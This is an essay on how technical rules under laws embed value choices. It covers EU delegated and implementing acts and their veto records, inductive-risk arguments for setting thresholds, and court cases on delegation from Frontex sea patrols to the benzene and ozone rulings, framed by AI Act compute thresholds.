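# Value choices in technical rules for AI evaluations and compute thresholds

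## How technical rules are made under a law, and how values enter them

Legislatures seldom write every rule that a law needs. A food statute may forbid the sale of unsafe food and leave an agency or ministry to decide how much lead in baby food is unsafe. A statute on cars may cap exhaust emissions and leave engineers and officials to design the test drive that laboratories use to measure them. These are subordinate rules, meaning binding or quasi-binding rules that a body other than the legislature makes under a law.

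In the European Union these rules far outnumber the laws above them. Parliament and the Council of member state ministers adopted 415 files under the ordinary legislative procedure between July 2019 and July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Over the same term the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent Parliament 901 delegated acts, one of the two main types of subordinate rule. The Commission adopts even more implementing acts, the other main type, with 1,916 in 2023 alone, according to its *Working of committees in 2023* (2024).

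A full legislature could not review that volume line by line, and few of its members could judge a toxicology file. A number in a statute also stays until both chambers agree on a replacement, which can take years, while the science or technology behind it may change in months.

Setting a number that looks technical can involve a value choice, meaning a decision that evidence alone cannot settle because it weighs interests, harms or errors against each other. For example, a limit on a contaminant in food leaves some risk to the people who eat the food and imposes some cost on the people who grow it. A regulator can measure the risk and the cost, but those measurements do not determine how much of one to trade for the other.

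Lawmakers have recently begun to handle artificial intelligence this way. The EU's AI Act is a 2024 regulation on AI systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, down to systems with few duties or none. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The most capable of these models carry extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to them. One rough way to identify them is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a legal presumption apply.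 Regulators can also use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Act sets a compute threshold and lets the Commission change it, but leaves nearly all the detail on evaluations to lower-level texts.

### The layers of EU rules

The basic act is a regulation or directive, passed by Parliament and the Council, that grants the power to make subordinate rules. The legislature must decide the essential elements, meaning those that involve political choices, in the basic act, and the EU courts can strike down a subordinate rule that decides any of them. Bellenghi and Vos (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Constitutional Architecture of EU Executive Rulemaking* that this requires an ambiguous line between the political and the technical.

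In 2009, the Treaty of Lisbon separated the Commission acts that rank below a basic act into two types. A delegated act, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, supplements or amends non-essential parts of the basic act. An implementing act, under Article 291, sets uniform conditions for applying the basic act and may not add to or change it. Parliament can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act.

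The legislature's choice between delegated and implementing acts therefore matters a good deal, but it follows no clear principle. Bellenghi and Vos compare two lists of things that companies may put in food, which do much the same job. The list of food additives sits in an annex to the basic act, and Parliament can block changes to it. The list of novel foods sits in an implementing regulation, and the Commission changes it through further implementing acts, which Parliament cannot block. The Court of Justice has left the choice between the two types largely to the legislature, so it becomes part of the negotiations over each new law. The European Parliament complains that in several negotiations between 2019 and 2024, the Council and the Commission wanted implementing acts where Parliament thought the subject called for delegated ones. Sometimes the negotiators dropped delegation and wrote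 the detail into the law.

Two further layers are not strictly binding. One is the harmonised standard, a document that one of the European standards bodies writes at the Commission's request. Technical committees, in which industry usually supplies much of the expertise, prepare the draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The company may prove compliance some other way, but that is usually slower and riskier. A member state or Parliament may object to a standard, and the Commission then decides how to respond.

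Standards are voluntary, but they can affect when legal duties take effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU sectoral law. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek news report, the delay reflected the need to have standards and support measures in place first.

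Guidelines are the lowest layer. The Commission writes them to explain how it interprets a law, and it has issued guidelines on the AI Act's banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. They do not bind courts, but a company that departs from its enforcer's published interpretation takes a risk.

### How a delegated act becomes law

The legislature first defines, in the basic act, the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates. Commission officials then draft the delegated act. Since a 2016 agreement between the institutions, they have had to consult experts from every member state, but those experts only advise. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and may send their own experts to the meetings. Bellenghi and Vos found that Parliament rarely sends anyone,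 and that when it does, committee secretariat staff attend instead of elected members. The Commission usually also collects public comments.

Once the Commission has adopted the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which can object within a time limit set by the basic act. For a 2025 act that defined low-carbon hydrogen, they had two months, as Denys reported in *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen*, and they got an extension until November so that the plenary could vote. The AI Act allows three months, which can be extended by another three. Either institution can block the act, but neither can amend it. A basic act may also let either of them revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

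The voting rules favour the Commission. Parliament normally decides by a majority of the votes cast, but to block a delegated act it needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 when all 720 seats are filled. A member who abstains or misses the vote in effect helps the Commission. The Council needs a reinforced qualified majority to block an act, which is 72% of the member states (20 of the 27) representing 65% of the population. The objection to the hydrogen act fell well short of Parliament's threshold. Agence Europe's *MEPs back delegated act on low-carbon hydrogen* (2025) reports 180 votes for the objection and 373 against. A month later Parliament also rejected motions from the Left and Socialist groups against a delegated act on the definition of prohibited weapons, and the minutes, the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025), note the special majority.

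Parliament does sometimes veto a delegated act. In April 2026 the Commission adopted one on biofuels whose crops push farming onto new land elsewhere. It would have classed soyabean oil as a high-risk feedstock (OFI Magazine, 2026) and phased down the use of soya-based fuel until 2030. Parliament rejected it by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions (European Parliament, *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use*, 2026). The votes against the act exceeded the required majority of all members by 27.

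### How an implementing act becomes law

Here the member states do the checking, through committees of national officials that the Commission chairs. This system is called comitology, and it had 334 committees in 2023. The Commission drafts the act and posts important drafts online for four weeks of public comment. The committee then votes. Most basic acts prescribe the examination procedure, which uses a qualified majority of 55% of the states (15 of the 27) representing 65% of the population. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission must take the utmost account of the committee's opinion but need not follow it.

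In sensitive fields, the committee quite often has no qualified majority for or against, which counts as delivering "no opinion". The consequences differ by procedure. The following table draws on the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), and its last row covers an older procedure that still governs some food rules.

| Procedure | Qualified majority in favour | Qualified majority against | No opinion |
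|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Commission adopts the act | Commission cannot adopt it, but may amend the draft or go to the appeal committee | Commission may adopt it, with exceptions |
| Appeal committee (also national representatives) | Commission adopts the act | Commission cannot adopt it | Commission may adopt it |
| Regulatory procedure with scrutiny | Commission adopts the measure unless Parliament or Council objects | Council decides; Parliament can still object | Council decides; Parliament can still object |

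Under the examination procedure, however, "no opinion" blocks the draft if it concerns taxation, financial services, certain trade safeguards or the health and safety of humans, animals or plants. It also blocks the draft if the basic act says so or if a simple majority of the committee opposes it. The Commission can then take the same text to the appeal committee, and if that committee also gives "no opinion", the Commission may adopt it.

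Parliament and the Council have only a weak right of scrutiny over implementing acts. Either may object that a draft exceeds the powers in the basic act, and the Commission must then review the draft and announce whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. The Commission also does not have to wait for Parliament's view before it adopts an act. In 2026 Parliament voted by 460 to 189 to object to the renewed authorisation of a genetically modified maize, NK603 × T25. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026) shows that the Commission had already taken that decision on 29 June. The objection was not binding, whereas Parliament's objection to the biofuel act, with 388 votes, had blocked that act.

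The regulatory procedure with scrutiny, in the table's last row, dates from 2006. Lawmakers can no longer write it into new laws, but it still applies under older laws that they have not updated. A committee of national representatives votes on the measure, and either Parliament or the Council can then block it. They can do so only on the grounds that the measure exceeds the Commission's powers, conflicts with the aim or content of the basic act, or breaches the principles of subsidiarity or proportionality. They can veto a delegated act on other grounds too.

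CAP Reform's *Contrasting recent decisions on pesticides* compares two cases from late 2023 in which the procedure determined the outcome. Parliament opposed both the renewal of the weedkiller glyphosate and a higher residue limit for the fungicide tricyclazole in imported rice. National governments failed to reach a qualified majority on either. The glyphosate renewal was an implementing act, so the Commission adopted it for ten years. The residue limit came under the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, so Parliament's objection of 14 December blocked it.

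### How often anyone uses the veto

The European Parliament reports that it objected to 16 delegated acts between December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty entered into force, and July 2024. It received 166 delegated acts in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the next and 901 in the one after that, so it vetoed a little under 1% of the 1,713 total. Bellenghi and Vos, who used the institutions' public register, counted 14 objections by Parliament, which gives a similar rate, and seven by the Council. Parliament also voted down 15 proposed objections in its 2019–2024 term, so members propose more than it adopts.

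Parliament blocks measures more often under the older procedure, the regulatory procedure with scrutiny. In the 2019–2024 term it blocked nine of the 359 measures it received, or about one in forty. Most such measures now concern food and health (40 of the 57 that the Commission adopted in 2023), where members have strong views and constituents write to them.

Parliament adopted 50 resolutions on implementing acts in the same term, none of them binding. Bellenghi and Vos doubt that these resolutions achieve much, and compare them with the Council's use of its own right of scrutiny. When they wrote in 2021, the Council had used that right only once, and the Commission dropped the provisions the Council objected to. Parliament objected to glyphosate in 2017, but the Commission still renewed the substance for five years.

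Member states rarely reject the Commission's drafts. Of the 2,039 opinions that committees delivered in 2023, one was negative, on labelling rules for two novel food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew that draft. Another 31 were "no opinion". The appeal committee took up 22 drafts, 21 of them from the health and food safety department, and delivered "no opinion" on all of them. The Commission adopted all 22. In the most contested cases, governments have tended to leave the decision to the Commission, whether because they are truly divided or because abstaining is convenient. The Commission dislikes this arrangement and in 2017 proposed changes to deal with "no opinion" in sensitive areas, but by 2023 Parliament and the Council were still far apart on the proposal.

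Parliament uses its veto over delegated acts one time in a hundred. Bellenghi and Vos report the usual explanations: the acts are technical, Parliament has a heavy workload, and a veto needs a high majority. The Commission may also draft with the veto in mind and leave out whatever would provoke it, in which case a low count would be a sign that the check works. We can't tell from the figures which of these explanations is right. But they do rule out the simplest version of the charge that values are settled beyond democratic reach, because Parliament can veto delegated acts and has done so as recently as 2026. The charge has more force for implementing acts.

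### Why evidence alone cannot fix a threshold

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to restrict a product, and the evidence puts the probability that the product causes serious harm at *p*. The regulator can go wrong in two ways. Restricting a harmless product is a false alarm, with cost *c*. Leaving a harmful one on the market is a miss, with cost *m*. If correct decisions cost nothing, restricting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Restriction is the cheaper course when

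*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*).

The right-hand side depends only on how bad one error is compared with the other, not on the product's chemistry or code. A regulator who thinks a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm should act when the probability is above 1/100, or 1%. One who thinks it is four times worse should act above 1/5, or 20%. If the evidence puts the probability at 5%, the first restricts the product and the second leaves it alone, though they may agree on every fact. More research would end their dispute only if it pushed the probability below 1% or above 20%.

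The formula itself also involves a choice. If a ban costs producers the same whether or not the product is dangerous, and prevents all the harm from a dangerous product, the regulator should act when *p* > *c*/*m*. The 1% threshold then barely changes, but the 20% threshold rises to 25%.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the classic account of it in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

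In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described questions that sound scientific but that science cannot in practice answer. He calculated that directly testing whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would take about eight billion mice. For questions like that, there is no reliable *p* to put into the formula, but someone still has to set the limit.

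Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends the argument to choices made during research, using studies of cancer in rats exposed to dioxin. Different pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling borderline slides cancerous leads to more false alarms, while calling them benign leads to more missed dangers. Researchers face similar choices when they set the level of statistical significance and decide whether to assume that very small doses do no harm. The probability an expert reports may therefore already reflect some weighing of errors.

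The best-known reply predates Douglas's paper. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey face different stakes, so a single verdict of "safe" could not serve both, but a probability would. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis.

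In his 2013 paper *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, Gregor Betz argued that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who is unsure of the 5% can report a range of 2% to 9%, or describe what would follow from each way of reading the slides.

Hedging helps in some cases. If the expert gives a range of 2% to 9%, the regulator with a 1% threshold should still act and the one with a 20% threshold should still hold off, so neither needs the expert's private judgement about errors. But a third regulator, who thinks a miss is 24 times worse than a false alarm, has a threshold of 4%, which is inside the range, so the estimate doesn't determine whether to act. This regulator must choose a number within the range or adopt a rule for cases of doubt, which is another value choice.

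The dispute between these philosophers matters less for rulemaking than it first appears, because someone has to make the value choices either way. If Rudner and Douglas are right, experts make them whether they mean to or not. If Jeffrey and Betz are right, experts can give probabilities free of value choices, but somebody else must then supply *c* and *m*. EU food law formally follows Jeffrey's plan, since a scientific agency assesses the risk while the Commission and the member states decide what to do about it. Parliament appealed to that division in 2017 over glyphosate, when it objected that the Commission had relied too heavily on the agency's science and too little on precaution and other legitimate factors.

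A maximum level or a pass mark has to be a single figure, and whoever sets that figure takes a position on *c* and *m*, knowingly or not. A legislature could fix the ratio between them itself, but it more often requires a rule to ensure "a high level of protection". That phrase favours avoiding misses without stating how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss, so the body that writes the subordinate rule has to settle the ratio.

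### The case for delegation

There are reasonable grounds for letting a regulator with expert advice set the number a law leaves open. People who understand a test know how it fails, and so what a false alarm or a miss would look like in practice. A parliament that voted on the number directly would still need them. Regulators and their experts can also revise the number when the evidence changes. Speed is another advantage, though a less clear-cut one than its advocates suggest. The European Parliament can waive its objection period so that an urgent delegated act takes effect at once, and it did so 36 times between 2019 and 2024. Some of these waivers were due to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but Parliament attributes others to the Commission adopting acts late and then needing them to take effect quickly.

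Delegated rules also rest on consent, because an elected legislature chose to delegate, set the limits of the power and can change the law if it dislikes the results. The 2026 changes to the AI Act are an example. Besides moving the dates, lawmakers clarified what counts as a "safety component", so that functions which merely assist a user or improve performance do not automatically attract high-risk duties, and they banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. This consent is limited because lawmakers approve a power in general terms, often years before anyone knows which trade-offs it will be used to settle. Bellenghi and Vos note that Parliament also cannot introduce a bill by itself when it dislikes how the Commission has used a power, which is one of their reasons for wanting to give Parliament a veto over implementing acts.

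Good results may not be enough to make people accept an authority's right to decide. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes that acceptance from how well the authority performs. Social media companies greatly widened access to public speech but still faced a crisis of trust, because users asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri writes mainly about AI systems and the companies behind them, and the argument applies only partly to EU rule-making, since a public body adopts a delegated act under a statute, unlike a platform's content policy. Still, the argument weighs against defending a threshold solely by citing the credentials of the people who chose it.

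Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, who studied EU food regulation, argued in 1997 that national officials on its committees do more than bargain for their governments. The officials meet repeatedly, share a technical language and have to give each other reasons, which Joerges and Neyer called "deliberative supranationalism". On this view, a committee may weigh values better than a plenary vote along party lines would. Bellenghi and Vos accept that this kind of deliberation works for most decisions, which pass without heated controversy. The single negative opinion of 2023 fits that account, but it would fit equally well if committees approved drafts with little scrutiny. Deliberation has worked less well in hard cases such as the Commission's draft authorisations of genetically modified organisms, on which member states never agreed in committee between 2004 and 2015. Much of that disagreement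 was ethical and economic, and a shared technical language could not resolve it.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how good the deliberation is. In 2023 the Commission adopted 1,916 implementing acts but put 73 drafts out for public comment. When applicants asked to see how individual member states had voted in a committee, the Commission refused, saying that disclosure would undermine its decision-making. The EU's General Court annulled that refusal in June 2023, and the Commission appealed.

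## Border patrols, benzene and green investment: where courts draw the line

When a veto fails, or nobody attempts one, a court may still strike down a subordinate rule. EU judges can do so if the rule decides an essential element. The rough American counterpart is the non-delegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without some guidance on how to use it. If judges took either doctrine at face value, the larger value choices would stay out of technical rules. They have rarely enforced them, but a few cases show roughly how far a court will go.

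### Rules for stopping boats

The leading EU case concerns sea patrols. In 2010 the Council adopted a decision on sea border operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. It allowed border guards to stop, board and search a ship if they suspected it of helping people evade border checks. They could also seize the ship, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. A second part covered rescues and where to put people ashore afterwards. Priority went to the non-EU country the boat had left or passed through, unless the operation's plan provided otherwise.

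The Council adopted these rules under the Schengen Borders Code, the regulation on the EU's external borders, rather than as legislation. The Code described border surveillance in a few short paragraphs and allowed "additional measures" to supplement its non-essential elements. Such measures went through the regulatory procedure with scrutiny.

According to *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* (den Heijer and Tauschinsky, 2013), the Commission had first asked a working group of experts from the member states, Frontex, the UN refugee agency and the International Organisation for Migration to write guidelines. The group could not agree on what refugee law required, on Frontex's role or on where to land people. The Commission then wrote its own draft, which did not get enough support in the committee of national officials. The Council took over the draft and split it into binding rules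 on interception and "non-binding guidelines" on rescue and landing.

In Parliament, 336 members voted to block the draft and 253 voted against blocking it, but a veto needed 369 votes, a majority of all 736 members. Parliament's civil liberties committee then voted unanimously to ask for a lawsuit, and the President of Parliament brought one.

The Council replied that Parliament could not sue because it had not used its veto. In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that Parliament's chance to scrutinise a measure beforehand does not replace review by a court. The Court then annulled the whole decision.

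The Court of Justice started from the settled rule that the legislature may not delegate the essential elements of a law. It said a provision is essential if adopting it requires "political choices falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature". This classification must rest on objective factors that a judge can review, and it must take account of the particular features of the field. The Court therefore rejected the Council's argument that the legislature may decide for itself which elements are essential.

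The patrol rules were essential for two reasons. First, writing them required weighing conflicting interests. Depending on the political choice made, using force against a boat could be compulsory, optional or forbidden, and boarding a foreign ship could intrude on the rights of the country whose flag it flies. Second, the rules allowed guards to arrest people and take them somewhere against their will. The Court held that this could interfere with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved.

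The Court treated the guidelines as binding despite their title, because the decision required every Frontex operation to include them in its operational plan, and the people running an operation had to follow that plan. The Council's legal service, in the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), read this part narrowly, saying that the judges had looked at the effects of the text and had not held that truly non-binding measures can contain essential elements. If that is right, guidelines that companies follow only because they fear the enforcer's view are hard to challenge as an improper use of delegated power, even though they may settle a good deal.

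Patrols continued after the judgment because the Court, at Parliament's request, kept the rules in force until a proper law replaced them. The Commission proposed a regulation in April 2013, and Parliament and the Council passed it in 2014. Parliament had never challenged the aims of the rules, so the lawsuit achieved what it wanted by changing who took the decision.

### What makes a choice political

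The idea behind the judgment is much older than the Lisbon Treaty. *Köster* (1970) was a dispute over deposits that grain traders lost when they did not use their licences. The Court of Justice held that the Council had to settle only the basic elements of a policy itself and could leave the rest to the Commission. In *Germany v Commission* (1992), Germany argued unsuccessfully that only the Council could bar farmers who had overclaimed sheep subsidies from receiving the next year's payments. The Court treated provisions as "essential" only if they gave concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of Community policy, and it thought that penalties merely supported a policy already chosen.

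Den Heijer and Tauschinsky argue that, on that older approach, the doctrine mainly stopped the Commission from using subordinate rules to amend the basic act. A basic act could be quite vague as long as it stated the policy's main objectives. The 2012 judgment added a limit that applies even when a subordinate rule fits its basic act, because some matters by their nature belong in legislation. The Council's lawyers read the judgment similarly and warned that it could narrow what the legislature delegates in future.

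Nobody has a firm definition of a political choice. The Court's formula is partly circular, because it reserves for the legislature the choices that fall within the legislature's responsibilities. Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General who advised the Court, was more concrete and would have counted matters that affect fundamental rights or relations with other countries, as well as sensitive or controversial issues. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky conclude that the judgment describes the core of what only the legislature may do and leaves the outer limits to later cases. They could not tell whether the judgment would reach fields such as agriculture, where the Court had long allowed the Commission wide discretion.

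Read literally, the words about weighing conflicting interests would cover almost any limit value, including a maximum level for lead in baby food. If the test depended on those words alone, the Commission could set hardly any numbers. The test must therefore depend on something more, which the EU's judges had a chance to identify in a dispute about nuclear power.

### Nuclear power as a green investment

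The Taxonomy Regulation, which Parliament and the Council passed in 2020, defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable for investors. An activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective, such as limiting climate change, and do no significant harm to the others. It must also respect minimum safeguards and meet technical screening criteria, which the Commission writes in delegated acts. Corporate disclosure rules and the EU standard for green bonds both use the classification.

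In March 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that let some nuclear and fossil gas projects qualify as green investments, under conditions. France welcomed it and Germany opposed it. Motions to object failed in both the Council and Parliament, according to a research note by the staff of the Deutscher Bundestag, *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025* (2025). Austria sued in October 2022. Luxembourg supported Austria, and nine member states supported the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025).

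The law firm Philip Lee's *EU Energy Case Law Update* (2025) reduces Austria's sixteen pleas to three main arguments. Austria argued that nuclear power could not be called harmless because accidents and waste pose environmental risks, and that the act would fragment the market. It also made the constitutional argument that classing nuclear power as sustainable is an essential policy choice, so Parliament and the Council had to make it.

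The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case on 10 September 2025. Its reasons appear in French in the Tribunal de l'UE's *Autriche c. Commission* (2025). The judges took their definition of essential elements from the border case. They then located the Taxonomy Regulation's political choices in its environmental objectives, the conditions that every activity must meet and the requirements for the screening criteria. The legislature had also excluded one technology by name, electricity from solid fossil fuels such as coal. The judges held that by leaving every other technology open, the legislature had made the political choices reserved to it. The Commission only had to apply the conditions to particular activities, which the judges did not consider an essential element.

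Austria replied that member states were deeply divided over nuclear power. The General Court held that this was irrelevant because the treaty reserves the essential elements of a field for legislation, not its political and controversial elements. The court therefore did not follow Mengozzi's suggestion that controversial issues might be essential.

Austria also argued that the act interfered with financial companies' fundamental rights to property and business freedom. The judges accepted that a serious interference would need legislation, but found that Austria had offered no evidence of one. The main difference between the two cases may be how seriously the rules affected people's rights. The Schengen Borders Code and the Taxonomy Regulation both stated aims and left a lot open, but only the patrol rules let officials use force against people. A classification that makes borrowing cheaper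 for a power company is much less serious. A threshold that requires an AI company to do extra paperwork probably is too, although a rule that kept a company's product off the market would be a closer case.

The judgment is weakest in its treatment of the Taxonomy Regulation's silence on nuclear power. Lawmakers fought over the issue while negotiating the regulation in 2019, and settled on a text that neither included nor excluded nuclear power. The General Court treated that text as a decision to leave every technology open, but it could equally be a failure to decide that left the question to the Commission. The judges' practical reason was that a legislature cannot list every existing and future technology without its law going out of date. That reason is strong for new reactor designs, but nuclear power itself was already well known in 2020.

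A later part of the judgment bears even more directly on how regulators set limits. Austria argued that the precautionary principle, which lets the EU institutions act against a risk before scientists have fully established it, called for stricter conditions on nuclear plants. The principle does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable for society. The General Court said that scientific experts first assess the risk and the institutions then determine that level, which the judges called a political choice. The institutions must aim for a high level of protection, but it need not be the highest that is technically possible, and they may not aim for zero risk.

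The judgment therefore involves two kinds of political choice. The legislature must make some itself, but the Commission may make others, including how much risk is acceptable, if the basic act gives it the task. The distinction seems to depend on whether the legislature has already said something general about the subject and whether the rule seriously affects individual rights. When the Commission sets the acceptable level of risk, a court will intervene only if the result is manifestly inappropriate.

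Dörte Fouquet, director of the renewable energy lobby EREF (2025), called the ruling "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear". EREF's members compete with gas and nuclear power for investment, but EREF also complained that the ruling lets the Commission take politically sensitive decisions through delegated acts, and that is a fair description. The General Court also dismissed a challenge by the environmental group ClientEarth to the taxonomy's criteria for bioenergy, chemicals and plastics, according to the National Law Review.

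Austria appealed in November 2025 to the Court of Justice, which can consider only points of law. According to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling*, Austria argues that the General Court applied the wrong standard of review and that the Commission exceeded its powers by regulating fundamental issues.

A member state or Parliament as an institution can challenge an EU act without showing a special interest. A single member of Parliament sued over the same delegated act, claiming that the Commission had bypassed the legislature, but the General Court held in 2023 that this member had no standing, according to the Deutscher Bundestag note. In 2010 the President of Parliament sued on behalf of members who had lost a veto vote. Members who lose such a vote cannot sue on their own, so they need a president or a government willing to do it.

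### Benzene at ten parts per million, and at one

The American case closest to these questions concerns benzene, an industrial solvent found in petrol. It causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), a figure it took from a private standards body, the American National Standards Institute. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

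The statute told OSHA to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health. Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA presumed that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as the industry could manage without ruin. So when it proposed the new benzene limit, it asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

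In terms of the previous section's formula, OSHA had picked a very low threshold for acting. Almost any probability of harm, *p*, was enough, and the cost of a false alarm counted only when it threatened an industry's survival.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the new limit would have required about $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. By OSHA's figures, it would have lowered benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. Most of them worked in the rubber industry, where the first-year cost would have been about $1,390 per worker. Oil refiners would have spent about $82,000 per worker to protect 300 people. OSHA exempted petrol stations, which employed more than 795,000 people.

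The evidence on low doses was thin. Studies had found leukaemia in workers exposed to high doses. One influential interim report on two rubber plants in Ohio wrongly suggested that exposures there had ranged from zero to 15 ppm. The leading opinion called the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best".

Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the limit, but for different reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for himself and two others, held that OSHA had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit before it could lower it. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with that and would also have required the agency to compare costs with benefits. Four dissenters thought the statute contained no such requirement. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground.

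Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly would not count, while a reasonable person might well count a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He left OSHA to draw the line somewhere in that millionfold range, and he acknowledged that its answer would depend largely on policy. He put the burden of proof on the agency but did not ask for mathematical precision or scientific certainty.

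That last step was itself a value choice, because the side with the burden of proof usually loses when data are poor. OSHA's presumption put the risk of uncertainty on employers, while the Stevens opinion put it on workers, as Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent. The statute did not make clear which approach Congress preferred.

Rehnquist thought Congress had faced a hard choice between protecting workers from a substance with no known safe level, at whatever cost the industry could bear, and accepting some deaths in exchange for lower costs. Some members had objected that an earlier version of the bill seemed to demand complete safety, so Congress added the words "to the extent feasible" to satisfy them. In his view, those words concealed the disagreement. He argued that agencies could fill in details but elected representatives had to make the hard choices, so he would have struck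 down that part of the statute as it applied to such substances and made Congress decide.

Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago, sympathised with Rehnquist in *A Note on the Benzene Case*, published that summer, but objected that Rehnquist had offered no workable test of how much delegation is too much. Scalia thought the answer would depend on how important the power is, how technical the remaining judgements are, how far society agrees about the non-technical ones, and how urgently the government has to act. He thought the last two were better questions for a legislature than for the Supreme Court.

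Scalia still thought the nondelegation doctrine worth reviving. He reasoned that if a court strikes down a vague delegation, Congress can still pass the same policy as a law, whereas upholding it leaves judges to supply the content, because almost every agency rule ends up in court. In the benzene case, he wrote, the Stevens opinion had ended up "doing legislator's work". He suggested that the Court strike down just one statute as an example.

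The U.S. Supreme Court did not do so at its next opportunity, the cotton dust case *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). The justices upheld an exposure limit and rejected the industry's claim that OSHA must weigh costs against benefits. The majority held that Congress had struck that balance itself when it required protection up to the limit of what was feasible. In 1987 OSHA issued a new benzene limit of 1 ppm, this time with estimates of the leukaemia deaths it would prevent.

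### What Congress has to write

The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes under the non-delegation doctrine only in 1935, when it found two delegations in New Deal legislation too open-ended. Under the test it uses today, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1920s tariff case (Clarke 2026), and the Court has applied the test leniently.

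*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the best example, because the challengers raised the question that divides regulators over limit values. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limit on ozone. A lower court reasoned that ozone may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so anyone who picks a number has to decide how much harm to tolerate. It found that neither the statute nor the agency had supplied a criterion for that decision, and held that the statute, as the agency had interpreted it, delegated power unconstitutionally.

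The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent on the result. It held that "requisite" means neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and that this was enough guidance. Congress did not have to set a fixed criterion for how much harm is too much. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, had once hoped the Court would strike down a statute like this as an example.

The Court did find that Congress had settled one value choice. Because the statute mentioned public health but not cost, the agency could not consider the cost of compliance when it set the standard. Congress thus decided whose interests counted, and left the agency to decide how much to protect them. Many statutes on limit values divide the choices similarly, which leaves agencies a great deal of discretion.

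In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended a forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. The change matters most for questions such as the one in the benzene case, whether a statute requires a significant risk before an agency can regulate, though the Stevens opinion had already given little weight to OSHA's view on that question. The ruling has less effect on the numbers agencies set. Where a statute gives an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set an "appropriate" level, a court checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to an agency's findings of fact.

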